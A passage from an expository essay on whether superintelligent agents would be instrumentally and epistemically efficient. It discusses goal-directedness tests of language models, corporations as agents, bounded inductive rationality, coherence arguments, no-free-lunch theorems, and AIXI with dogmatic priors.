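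Researchers who test AI systems usually deal with this by giving the system a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing from up to five. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement had an error of about 10%. In a separate task, the researchers recorded how accurately each model could estimate a block's height, and from this they calculated how tall its towers would be if it made full use of that ability. They then placed its actual performance on a scale from random choice to full use:

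$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{random}}{\text{full use of ability} - \text{random}}$$

If random towers average 15 cm, a model that can build 17 cm towers but builds 16.5 cm ones scores 0.75. In tests in spring 2025, most models scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements.

If these models wanted tall towers, they look instrumentally inefficient, because anyone watching could have suggested measuring again. A model that also preferred short answers might have been right to stop. A score of 1 would not establish efficiency either, because the scale compares a model with its own abilities. A model that is bad at measuring can score 1 even if a human with a ruler could build a taller tower.

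A similar problem arises in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, find its way to a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards it. The model may have wrongly assumed that the key was useful, or it may have been attracted to keys for their own sake. Only the wrong assumption would be an error by the model's own preferences.

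Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's steps were broadly consistent with that map. This helps to distinguish a model that is lost from one that is heading somewhere else. The proof by Armstrong and Mindermann covers observers who see only behaviour, so it does not rule out learning preferences from internal activity, but Arghal and colleagues say that there is still no established method for attributing goals to such agents.

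### Are corporations superintelligent?

People often say that corporations are already superintelligences. The video transcript *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* summarises the argument for this: corporations can think about the world in general, outperform individuals at many cognitive tasks, and have goals that differ from humanity's. Some people who accept this argument conclude that corporations threaten human values just as a misaligned AI would, and need much tighter control.

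Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that corporations are at least intelligent agents. A corporation has goals, makes plans and uses its resources to carry them out. A large one is also distinct from even its most powerful members. Apple, for example, could dismiss Steve Jobs, one of its founders. The forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* adds that economists routinely model organisations as having preferences, and that organisations are very effective at satisfying them.

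Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* replies that the advantage of having more people depends on the task. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on the parts at once. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up Go in 2010, it could have done little better than let its strongest player play, and it would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov also won a chess game against "the World", a team open to anyone. In the article's view, corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and corporations are often worse at it than their cleverest employee.

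Corporations are not efficient either. A company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses a chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had recognised as a mistake for years. The investors could see the better strategy but had no way to profit from correcting the error, so it persisted. A company can therefore be inefficient even when its share price is efficient. Arbital adds that if companies were efficient, anyone could get the best reactor design people can imagine by paying a company for it under a well-written contract.

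These examples assume that a company's goal is to make money, which is open to dispute. Kuipers quotes a 1919 ruling against Ford, in which a Michigan court held that a business exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. He also cites legal scholars who think directors may consider employees, customers and the environment. Kuipers concludes that directors may do so if they can justify it by the shareholders' long-term interests. A company that turns down a profitable deal may therefore be making a mistake or pursuing a different goal. It may not even have a single goal, since its executives have interests of their own. An executive who avoids a profitable risk because she could go to prison for it may be choosing very well for herself.

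AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* takes a middle position, using Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any present group of people.

The evidence that corporations are inefficient is convincing, and it is compatible with Kuipers's argument, since an agent can have goals and pursue them clumsily. But it does not settle whether comparing corporations with AI is useful. The commenter who doubts that efficiency is a very useful property also doubts that it matters much here, and expects many ways of aligning an AI to work for organisations, and many ways of aligning organisations to work for AI. A tobacco company can do a lot of harm without a flawless strategy. The comparison fails where an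 argument depends on people being unable to outthink the system, because people regularly outthink companies.

### The boundedly rational inductive agent

Nobody has built an agent that is instrumentally efficient in the world at large, but there is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to take good advice. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does for choices roughly what logical induction does for probabilities. On each day $t$, the agent chooses one option from a finite set, estimates its reward as $e_t$, and then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It never finds out what reward the other options would have given. Preferences cause no difficulty here, because the rewards define them.

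The theory uses hypotheses in place of human critics. Each hypothesis is a program that recommends an option each day and predicts a reward $h_t$ for taking it. The hypotheses usually include every program that runs within some time limit. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

**No overestimation** requires that, in the long run, the agent's estimates $e_t$ are not higher on average than the rewards $r_t$ it gets. The average of $e_t - r_t$ may stay below zero but must not stay above it.

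**Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent may reject it only after trying it. The agent needs a test set $M$, a set of days on which it did what the hypothesis recommended, and a record of how the rewards compared with the promises:

$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

If the agent rejects the hypothesis on infinitely many days, this record must fall without limit as those days go by, which means the results must have fallen far short of the hypothesis's predictions.

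The two conditions are easy to meet separately but demanding together. An agent that always estimates zero never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 never has to test a hypothesis, since none can predict a higher reward. To meet both conditions, an agent with low estimates has to test the hypotheses that predict more, raise its estimates to match those that turn out to be accurate, and then earn as much as it estimates.

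For example, suppose the agent can choose each day between a known sum $x_t$ and a bet that pays the $2^t$-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Assume that it cannot predict these digits within its limits on computation. It should then take the bet when $x_t$ is below 0.5 and the sum when it is above. If $x_t$ alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, this earns 0.65 a day on average, compared with 0.5 for always betting and 0.55 for always taking the sum. The two conditions lead the agent to this policy as follows:

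1. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly $x_t$. It never breaks a promise, so after some point the agent's estimate can never be below $x_t$.
2. Another always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5. On average the bet pays 0.5, so this hypothesis does better than its promises when the agent tests it. The agent's estimates must therefore rise to at least 0.5 in the limit.
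3. The estimates are now at least as high as the larger of $x_t$ and 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn that much on average, and it can do so only by choosing correctly on almost all days.

The promises are essential because a simpler agent, which tried various policies and kept the one that brought the highest rewards, could keep the wrong one. This would happen if it tried a good policy on days when every option gave low rewards and a bad policy on days when every option gave high rewards. A promise can take the day into account, so a hypothesis that promises a reward of 0.2 on a low-reward day and delivers 0.2 has fulfilled its promise.

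Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction every day. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so a bankrupt one can bid again later. The allowances shrink fast enough that they add nothing to the agent's average overestimation in the long run.

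The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, though the extra factor can grow arbitrarily slowly. With only the same amount, it would fail because one of the hypotheses could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would never test that prediction, so it could never justify rejecting the hypothesis.

The paper proves several guarantees about the agent's long-run average reward. If some option always gives a reward of at least a certain amount, and a fast program can identify the option and calculate the amount, the agent will average at least that much. If an option's rewards are random, or merely unpredictable to the agent like the digits of π, the agent will average at least their mean. In the limit, the agent therefore avoids any scheme that would drain its money when it could have taken a guaranteed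 sum instead.

The theory also covers a case in which the definition of instrumental efficiency is hard to apply. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 0.5 or a box that contains a reward of 1 if a program has predicted that the agent will refuse it, and nothing otherwise. If the prediction is always right, an agent that takes the 0.5 leaves a full box behind, so a critic can say that it should have taken the box, but any agent that follows this advice finds the box empty. Many theories of learning judge an agent by its regret, the difference between the reward it got and the reward another choice would have given, and a predictable agent always fails by that standard here. Oesterheld and his colleagues judge advice by what happens when the agent follows it. The advice "take the box and get 1" overestimates the reward by 1 every time the agent tests it, so the agent learns to take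 the 0.5.

When two of these predictive agents play a game against each other, they can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself by a fixed move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, they can learn to cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also describes new ways for agents to cooperate if they predict an action's results from what tends to accompany it, and not only from what it causes. But the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, and two agents that meet all its conditions may also settle into betraying each other.

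The guarantees are weaker than instrumental efficiency in two ways. They concern only the reward for the current decision, so an agent can meet both conditions and still use up resources now that it will need later. They also hold only in the limit, like those of logical induction, whereas an efficient agent could not ignore excellent advice even once.

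## The argument that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task

Logical inductors and boundedly rational inductive agents become hard to improve on only in the limit. A commenter on Arbital's page about efficiency offers a much shorter argument, in which a superintelligence is efficient at every task simply because it is a superintelligence. The argument has two premises:

- **Correction:** An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
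- **Self-prediction:** A superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose people can foresee an error in one of the superintelligence's estimates. By the self-prediction premise, the superintelligence can foresee it too, and by the correction premise, it would already have corrected it. So no such error exists, and since this holds for any task, the superintelligence is efficient at every task. The commenter concludes instead that a superintelligence "cannot be efficient at any task", but this must be a slip, because it is the opposite of what they set out to prove.

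In the notation used earlier, let $b = E[A - X \mid G]$ be the average error that people can foresee in the estimate $A$. An agent that also knows $b$ can give $A - b$ instead, and then

$$E[(A - b) - X \mid G] = b - b = 0$$

The argument is therefore about the agent's final estimate, after it has made every correction it knows how to make.

### Knowing about a bias and removing it

The correction premise is close to a truism. If a valuer says £300,000 but thinks that this figure is £20,000 too high, her real estimate is £280,000. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* applies a similar idea to heuristic estimators, which estimate a mathematical quantity $Y$ from a set of arguments $\Pi$. It considers the requirement

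$$\text{est}\big(Y - \text{est}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi\big) = 0$$

An estimator that meets this requirement expects no error in its own estimate, given the same arguments. The researchers find important drawbacks in this formulation. Meeting the requirement also wouldn't be enough for efficiency. The toy-shop program that cannot represent a Christmas peak expects no error in its December forecast, so it could meet the requirement and still be wrong every year in a way that a shop assistant can foresee.

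An agent may also know about a bias that is not worth correcting. Suppose it estimates the price of each of the 25 million houses in a country. It could spend an hour on any one of them, but spending an hour on each in turn would take about 2,900 years. A critic who spends an hour on a single house may find that the agent's estimate is £500 too high. A sensible agent would spend most of its time where it expects the largest errors, so the remaining errors should be small. But under the definition of efficiency, an error of any size counts, and £500 may matter more to the owner than to the agent. The argument therefore supports a weaker claim, that a superintelligence would make no foreseeable error that it considered worth correcting.

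### Finding more errors than people do

The self-prediction premise is much more doubtful. The usual definitions of superintelligence don't mention predicting one's own errors. To get the premise from a definition, someone has to add that the system can predict its own errors about stars, houses, and everything else better than people can predict them, which is almost the same as saying that it is efficient at everything. The proof would then only spell out that definition, without giving any reason to expect that a real machine will meet it.

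The proof works only if the system is better than people at predicting the system's errors. It is not enough for the system to judge its own errors far better than people judge theirs, because outsiders may still be better at judging the system's errors. A good novelist may know her own weaknesses better than most people know theirs, but her editor can still point out a word she overuses.

The premise has some support that does not depend on definitions. An agent's past estimates and their outcomes are data, so a system that is far better than people at finding patterns in data should also find more of the patterns in its own record. This is a good reason to expect few foreseeable errors in its estimates of house prices, because thousands of sales a week show which valuations were wrong. It is a weaker reason to expect few in its estimates of the number of atoms in a star, because nobody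 will ever be able to count them and check.

But even a system that is much better at finding its own errors can miss one that people find. Suppose an agent's valuations are biased in ten districts. The agent discovers nine of these biases and corrects them. Local valuers discover only two, but one of them is the bias that the agent missed. The agent has found nine to their two and is still not efficient. For efficiency, it is not enough that the agent can predict more errors than people can. It has to predict all the ones they can:

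$$\{\text{errors people can predict}\} \subseteq \{\text{errors the agent can predict}\}$$

Arbital's hydrogen-atom argument, that a superintelligence could follow the same reasoning as its critics, fits this requirement better than the commenter's premise does. If the argument is right, the agent could reason as the local valuers do and find the tenth bias.

However, an agent that could follow a line of reasoning may never have thought of it. The agent also has to know which reasoning to trust, because someone can usually argue that an estimate is too high and someone else that it is too low. A logical inductor settles such disputes by letting traders win and lose money, but this guarantees only that it will eventually eliminate lasting biases. An agent that has made few estimates of a certain kind, or has had little feedback on them, may not yet know which arguments to trust.

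### Critics who know something, and critics who are lucky

People may also have information that the agent lacks. If a superintelligence forecasts that 80 guests will come to a wedding, and one family has privately decided to stay home, that family can predict that the forecast is probably too high. Comparing the agent only with people who have no relevant information that it lacks would save the argument. But the conclusion would then be much weaker than efficiency relative to all of humanity, because people collectively have a lot of private information.

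An agent can sometimes overcome this. If a stranger offers to bet a large sum that fewer than 80 guests will come, the agent should suspect that the stranger knows something and lower its forecast before deciding whether to accept. It could also ask the family. Neither method works if the people who know keep quiet and don't bet.

Other critics may only seem to know better. If 1,000 people toss coins to guess whether each of an agent's next ten estimates will be too high or too low, the chance that at least one of them gets all ten right is

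$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2^{10}}\right)^{1000} \approx 62\%$$

A critic who gets ten guesses right by luck will look like someone who can predict the agent's errors, but her chance of getting the next ten right is still only one in 1,024. This is another reason to choose the critic, or her rule, before the answers are known. With 1,000 critics guessing, a perfect record has to be about 15 guesses long before the chance that at least one of them gets it by luck falls below 5%.

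Another commenter on the Arbital page describes playing a trading game against people whose prices seemed efficient. The market might well have been wrong, so the commenter could have won any particular bet, but still expected to lose on average by betting at all.

### From estimates to strategies

The proof only mentions estimates. To extend it to strategies, suppose that the agent estimates the expected utility of each plan, writing $\hat U(\pi)$ for its estimate of plan $\pi$, and then chooses the plan $\pi_A$ with the highest estimate. Suppose people know of a plan $\pi'$ that is really better. Then

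$$\hat U(\pi_A) \ge \hat U(\pi') \quad \text{but} \quad E[U \mid \pi_A] < E[U \mid \pi']$$

These can both be true only if the agent overrates its own plan or underrates theirs. People could then foresee an error in one of its estimates, so the agent would not be epistemically efficient. An agent that makes efficient estimates therefore also makes efficient choices.

The extension also requires the agent to act on its estimates and to have considered $\pi'$. The agent might value the plan correctly if somebody suggested it but never come up with it itself, just as a mathematician can check a proof that she would not have found.

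The estimates must also remain unbiased after the agent picks the plan with the highest one. Suppose an old plan is known to be worth 105, and each of ten new plans is really worth 100. The agent's estimates of the new plans are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 115, so the agent will nearly always choose a new plan and lose 5. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Someone who knows that untried plans tend to disappoint could tell the agent to keep the old one. If the agent's estimates were efficient relative to people who had seen all of them, the agent would already have lowered the high ones.

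### When the outcome depends on the estimate

On some tasks, every agent makes a predictable error. Suppose an engineer builds a device that reads the probability an agent assigns to a lamp lighting up. The device lights the lamp if that probability is below 0.5 and leaves it dark otherwise. An answer of 0.3 is therefore 0.7 too low, and an answer of 0.9 is 0.9 too high. Every answer is off by at least 0.5, and anyone who knows how the device works can tell from the answer whether it is too high or too low.

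A superintelligence would understand all this as well as the engineer does, so the self-prediction premise holds. But the correction premise fails, because the outcome changes whenever the agent corrects its estimate.

This exception applies only if the device responds to the agent's estimate itself, for example by inspecting the agent's memory or running a copy of its program. If the device reads only what the agent announces, the agent can announce 0.3 while privately being certain that the lamp will light, and its private estimate will be right.

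The device also has to switch abruptly. Let $f(p)$ be the probability that the lamp lights when the agent's estimate is $p$. If $f$ is continuous, some estimate satisfies $f(p) = p$ and is therefore correct after the device reacts to it. For instance, if the lamp lights with probability $1 - p$, that estimate is 0.5. Public traffic forecasts are closer to this continuous case. The number of drivers who avoid a road rises gradually with the forecast probability of a jam, so some forecast should still come true after drivers have read it.

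Oesterheld and colleagues study a version for choices, the Simplified Adversarial Offer, which is the previous section's choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and a box that contains 1 only if the agent's program refuses it. Suppose the agent knows all the logical consequences of its own program, including what it is about to choose. If it knows that it will take the 0.5, it knows that the box is full and that it should take the box instead. If it knows that it will take the box, it knows that the box is empty and that it should take the 0.5. So the agent cannot both know its choice and make the best one. Oesterheld and colleagues call the example extreme and unrealistic, but point out that players in a strategic game also reason about each other and may want to prove each other wrong.

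Randomness can help with this problem, at a price. Suppose the agent takes the box with probability $q$, and the predictor runs the same program but cannot foresee how the agent's random choice will come out. The box is then full with probability $1 - q$, and the agent's average reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q) + q(1 - q)$$

If $q$ is one half, the box and the certain reward are both worth 0.5 on average, so no critic can point to a better option. But the agent could raise its average from 0.5 to about 0.56, the highest possible, by taking the box a quarter of the time. Whenever it took the certain reward, a critic could then object that the box was worth 0.75 on average. Yet an agent that responded by always taking the box would find it empty. Oesterheld and his colleagues think it implausible to require rational agents to randomise, mainly because minimising regret can mean minimising the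 reward an agent gets.

In some versions of the lamp example, an agent can keep its average error small by randomizing its estimate. Suppose the device runs a copy of the agent's program and lights the lamp if the copy's estimate is below 0.5. The agent and the copy each toss their own coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51. The lamp then lights half the time whichever estimate the agent gives, so the average error is only 0.01 in either direction. This fails if the device reads the agent's estimate after the toss, because the error is then as large as before. It also fails if the critics can see the copy's estimate, because they then know whether the lamp will light.

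### Flaws that optimisation removes

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives a different argument, which does not require an agent to know its own errors. An agent is coherent if its choices fit some consistent set of probabilities and a single utility function. An incoherent agent can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose someone prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi to a city she prefers to the one she is in. If she starts in Berkeley, three rides bring her back there $150 poorer, and she may then repeat the trip.

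Arbital gives a less obvious example, based on a puzzle called the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. No consistent utility function fits both choices. Suppose someone with these preferences holds the 10% chance of $1 million. She pays a cent to exchange it for the 9% chance of $5 million. The organiser then rolls a ten-sided die, and unless it shows a nine, she gets nothing under either gamble. If it shows a nine, she is now choosing between a guaranteed $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another cent to switch back. She has spent two cents to end up with the gamble she started with.

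Neither agent has to learn any decision theory to stop doing this. The traveller may notice that she keeps losing money, or an AI's programmers may notice that it is spending their money on taxis. Training that rewards better results will also tend to remove the behaviour. Arbital argues that if the pressure to get better results is strong and general enough, it will remove every flaw that people could have foreseen, because any flaw simple enough for people to predict and big enough for them to care about is easy enough to find and remove, and does enough damage to be worth removing.

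The article does not claim that the result will be perfectly coherent, because perfect coherence would take too much computation. Suppose an agent gives a theorem a probability of 60%. When asked for the probability that both the theorem and a certain lemma are true, it says 70%, because the lemma has suggested a proof. An observer can see that these answers are inconsistent, since the theorem and the lemma can't both be true with a higher probability than the theorem alone. But the inconsistency isn't foolish, because the agent thought of something new between the two answers.

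This argument avoids the circularity of the self-prediction premise because it gives a cause that would remove errors. But coherence is a much weaker property than efficiency. An agent that values every house 10% too high can be perfectly coherent. The same kind of pressure could remove that bias if somebody or something noticed the losses it caused. Anyone can see that the taxi rides are wasteful without knowing anything else about the world, but to see that a valuation was too high, somebody has to find out what the house was worth.

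Arbital lists several ways in which the argument could fail:

- The process that makes the agent powerful might reliably overlook one kind of incoherence, and the agent might tolerate it too.
- A foreseeable incoherence might do the agent no harm, so that removing it isn't worth even a tiny amount of computation.
- There may be a better way of reasoning than probability theory and decision theory, which people would mistake for incoherence.
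- Developers might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computers, and then prevent it from improving itself or building other agents.

A harmless incoherence would not let anyone suggest a better strategy, but it could still let people predict an error in the agent's estimates. An agent with such an incoherence could therefore be instrumentally efficient but not epistemically efficient.

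Critics of coherence arguments doubt that the pressure is strong enough. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, gives four conditions under which an agent would be likely to repair itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it to make fixing it a priority, want to fix it because of those losses, and be able to change its own preferences. The traveller might fail any of these conditions. She might never compare the three rides, or might conclude that spending $150 was fine because each ride was worth $50 to her. Grace thinks agents face some pressure towards coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

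Human behaviour supports her caution. Arbital itself notes that experimenters can easily get people to express inconsistent preferences, though people have had every opportunity to notice how this harms them. Developers can retrain an AI, but nobody can retrain a person, so the pressure on an AI to be consistent could be much stronger. Its strength would depend on what the developers measure and what they are willing to pay for.

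Another objection, which Grace credits to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, is that any behaviour is coherent for an agent with suitable preferences. The traveller might enjoy going round in circles, in which case she spent the $150 on something she wanted. If she can care about whole journeys and not only about where she ends up, no series of rides can prove her incoherent. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem with inferring preferences from behaviour, and the remedy is again to specify in advance what the agent wants.

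Grace doubts that AI systems would often become coherent by acquiring strange tastes of this kind. She expects an agent that becomes more coherent to resemble its earlier self, but with fewer conflicts. If it used to exchange a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting one particular sequence of exchanges for its own sake. It would waste less and pursue roughly its old goals more effectively. This makes the optimisation argument plausible as a prediction about what usually happens to systems that get plenty of feedback, but doesn't prove that it holds for every task.

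### Does anything depend on it?

These gaps would not trouble the commenter who doubts the usefulness of efficiency, and who thinks it is sufficient for many interesting conclusions about superintelligence but necessary for almost none. The commenter's one exception is conclusions about how hard it is for people to do anything useful, because people can still contribute as long as they can foresee some of a system's errors.

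The commenter also thinks that assuming an agent is smarter than people in every way makes the safety problem easier, and is willing to start by assuming epistemic efficiency relative to an average college graduate. Under that assumption, a designer can presumably rely on the system to understand whatever a graduate would, such as the obvious purpose of an instruction.

The reply on the page defends the concept partly by arguing that efficiency is very plausible given enough raw cognitive power, and it cites market prices and games as precedents. It also argues that an AI that is efficient in no domain is irrelevant, because it could not even play superhuman chess.

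This last point answers a different objection from the commenter's. The commenter doubts that much depends on efficiency in every domain, and a system could be efficient at chess and at nothing else. The chess example is also doubtful, because if human partners could still improve on the programs of 2006, those programs were superhuman but not efficient relative to the best players. They may well have been efficient relative to everyone else.

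## Why no agent is best in every possible environment

Taken literally, "all tasks" means every combination of an environment and a reward function, not only tasks that somebody might really set, such as playing chess, predicting house prices or seating wedding guests. No agent can be the best at all of them, and two environments are enough to prove this.

In both environments, the agent goes left or right on the first day, and only that choice affects its rewards. One environment gives a reward of 1 every day forever if the agent went left and nothing if it went right, and the other does the reverse. Before choosing, the agent gets no hint about which environment it is in.

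| First move | Average daily reward if left pays | Average daily reward if right pays |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hutter (2003) calls this problem HeavenHell in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The agent cannot learn from a mistake because the first reward arrives after the only choice that matters. No policy in the table dominates another, meaning that none does at least as well as another in both environments and better in one.

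Ranking the policies requires weighting the environments. If the environment that rewards going left has weight $w$ and the other has weight $1-w$, going left scores $w$ and going right scores $1-w$. Going left is better if $w$ is above one half and worse if it is below.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) measures the damage as regret, the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy for its actual environment. After $m$ days, an agent that went left has a regret of 0 in one environment and $m$ in the other. Hutter thinks this is harsh on an agent that made one wrong decision without the information to make a right one. He suggests also counting the agent's wrong decisions, judging each from the position the agent was in at the time. By that count, the agent has made one error in $m$ days, so its error rate falls towards zero as $m$ grows.

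Some environments have no such trap and are still hard for every agent. Hutter describes a class in which exactly one of a large number of outputs is correct. Suppose one of a million codes opens a safe, and nothing indicates which. Whatever order an agent tries the codes in, its first 999,999 attempts will fail on some safe. Another agent might open that safe at once by luck, but it would do just as badly on a different one.

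### No free lunch

With the right weights, these differences cancel out. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this for search problems in 1997, in what they called a no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a searcher wants to find a coin quickly, and each of three boxes may or may not contain one. There are eight arrangements, and whichever box she opens first contains a coin in four of them. If that box is empty, four arrangements remain, and the second box she opens contains a coin in two of them. If that box is empty too, two arrangements remain, and the third box contains a coin in one of them. These numbers are the same whatever order she opens the boxes in, so if all eight arrangements count equally, no order is better than another.

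In general, let $f$ assign a value to each of a finite number of options, and let $d$ be the list of values that a search finds after trying $m$ different options. For any two search methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum covers every possible $f$ with equal weight. Any measure of success that depends only on $d$ therefore has the same average for both methods. The theorem ignores computing time, and it assumes that no method tries the same option twice. A searcher who keeps reopening an empty box really is worse than the others.

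Wolpert had published similar results for learning in 1996. Suppose a learner has seen nine 1s in a row and has to predict the next bit. Only two ten-bit sequences begin with nine 1s, and one of them ends in 0. If all sequences count equally, predicting 1 is no better than predicting 0, and the same is true after any other beginning.

Critics dispute the seemingly neutral assumption that all possibilities count equally, because it amounts to assuming that experience is useless. There are fewer than $2^{900}$ programs shorter than 900 bits, so they can produce fewer than one in $2^{100}$ of all sequences of 1,000 bits. Uniform averaging therefore gives nearly all the weight to sequences with no pattern that a much shorter program could capture. Real tasks do have patterns. For example, neighbouring houses tend to have similar prices, and a chess move that won yesterday will often win again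 today.

Defenders of the theorems can accept this. In their view, the theorems show that an algorithm succeeds because its assumptions match the problems it is given. The theorems give no reason to doubt that one agent could outperform another at everything people care about, but they do rule out arguing that it must because it is better at learning in general, regardless of the environment.

### The Legg-Hutter score

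The researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a different set of weights in 2007. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they gave simple environments more weight than complicated ones. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define a general version of the score. With the usual weights for simplicity, it is

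$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent's policy.
- $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of all computable environments, roughly those that a computer program could simulate. Each comes with its own rewards.
- $V_\nu^\pi$ is the total reward that the policy earns on average in the environment $\nu$. Later rewards count for less, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
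- $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$ on some chosen universal machine, a computer that can run any program.

An environment that needs a 20-bit program counts $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as much as one that needs 30 bits. These weights make experience useful again. A program that prints 1s forever is normally shorter than one that prints nine 1s and then a 0, so after nine 1s, another 1 is the better prediction. No agent can score exactly 1, because one environment never gives any reward, or exactly 0, because another always gives the maximum.

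### AIXI and the sense in which it is optimal

AIXI is the agent that maximises this score. Hutter's definition amounts to the following procedure:

1. List every program that could be the environment, and give a program of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-\ell}$.
2. Discard the programs that would have produced different observations from those so far.
3. For each possible policy, work out the total future reward under each remaining program, and average these totals using the weights.
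4. Take the next action of the policy with the highest average, observe the result, and go back to step 2.

No computer can carry out this procedure exactly, so AIXI is an ideal and leaves open what a machine with limited computation should do.

Genewein and colleagues state that no other agent gets a higher average reward than AIXI over all computable environments with these weights, though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every one. In HeavenHell, AIXI goes left if the programs in which going left is rewarded have more total weight, and if it is in the other environment, it gets no reward from then on. They add that a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. If both have the same training data, AIXI is only certain to overtake it as the set of benchmarks grows towards all computable tasks.

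This optimality follows from the definitions, since the score is a weighted average and AIXI maximises it. In 2003 Hutter made a stronger claim, which he expected to be true but had not proved, that AIXI is "universally optimal", meaning that no program could solve or learn tasks significantly faster. He already knew from HeavenHell that no agent could come close to the best possible reward in every environment, so part of the difficulty was to say what a proof of universal optimality would have to show.

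### Every policy is Pareto optimal

One candidate was Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. This is Pareto efficiency from economics, with environments in place of people. Hutter had proved that AIXI has this property, and he considered it necessary for any agent that aims to be optimal.

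Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy has it, including the policy of never doing anything. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a rival dominates the idle policy. It must earn more somewhere, so there is some history that both policies could have produced, after which the rival acts and the idle policy does not.
2. Construct an environment that first reproduces this history. It then pays the maximum for ever if the agent stays idle at that point, and nothing for ever if it does anything else.
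3. The rival earns less than the idle policy in this environment, so it does not dominate it after all.

The same construction works for any other policy. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", because each one rewards the policy it was built for and punishes a rival. They are versions of HeavenHell with a delay before the fatal choice. A program for a buddy environment only needs to store a finite history and a single action, so the environment is computable even when the policy isn't. These environments are simple enough that the result also holds in much smaller classes of environments, and Leike extends it to policies that choose at random. Pareto optimality may still be necessary for an optimal agent, but in these classes every policy satisfies it.

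### The dogmatic prior

The weighted average excludes some policies, but which ones depends on the weights. A prior is the set of weights an agent has before it observes anything. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, however poor, there is a prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as AIXI expects it to earn more than some small amount $\varepsilon$.

Suppose AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. A policy that gets every third bit right and all the others wrong averages about 0.33 per bit, less than the 0.5 from tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves just like the usual mixture of all computable environments while the agent follows this policy, but gives no reward ever again after a single departure from it. They give this environment about $1/\varepsilon$ times as much weight as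 the usual mixture. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, AIXI is about 99% sure that departing from the policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI therefore values departing from it at less than 0.01, even if it would get the maximum reward in all the other cases. Following the policy is worth about 0.33, so AIXI follows it.

Experience does not correct this. As long as AIXI obeys, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change. AIXI would have to disobey once to learn which is true, but it expects that disobeying would lose it all future reward. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

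AIXI still learns to predict the reward its own policy will receive. Its lasting error is about what would happen if it acted differently, so it may estimate everything it observes very accurately and still choose a worse action than an onlooker could.

### Changing the universal machine

The prior depends on the universal machine, because the same environment may have a short program on one machine and a long one on another. Leike and Hutter prove that this choice can change the ranking almost completely:

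- **AIXI can score near the minimum.** Choose a computable policy with nearly the lowest possible score, and give AIXI a dogmatic prior for it. AIXI then follows that policy for so long that the remaining rewards, which count for very little, cannot rescue its score.
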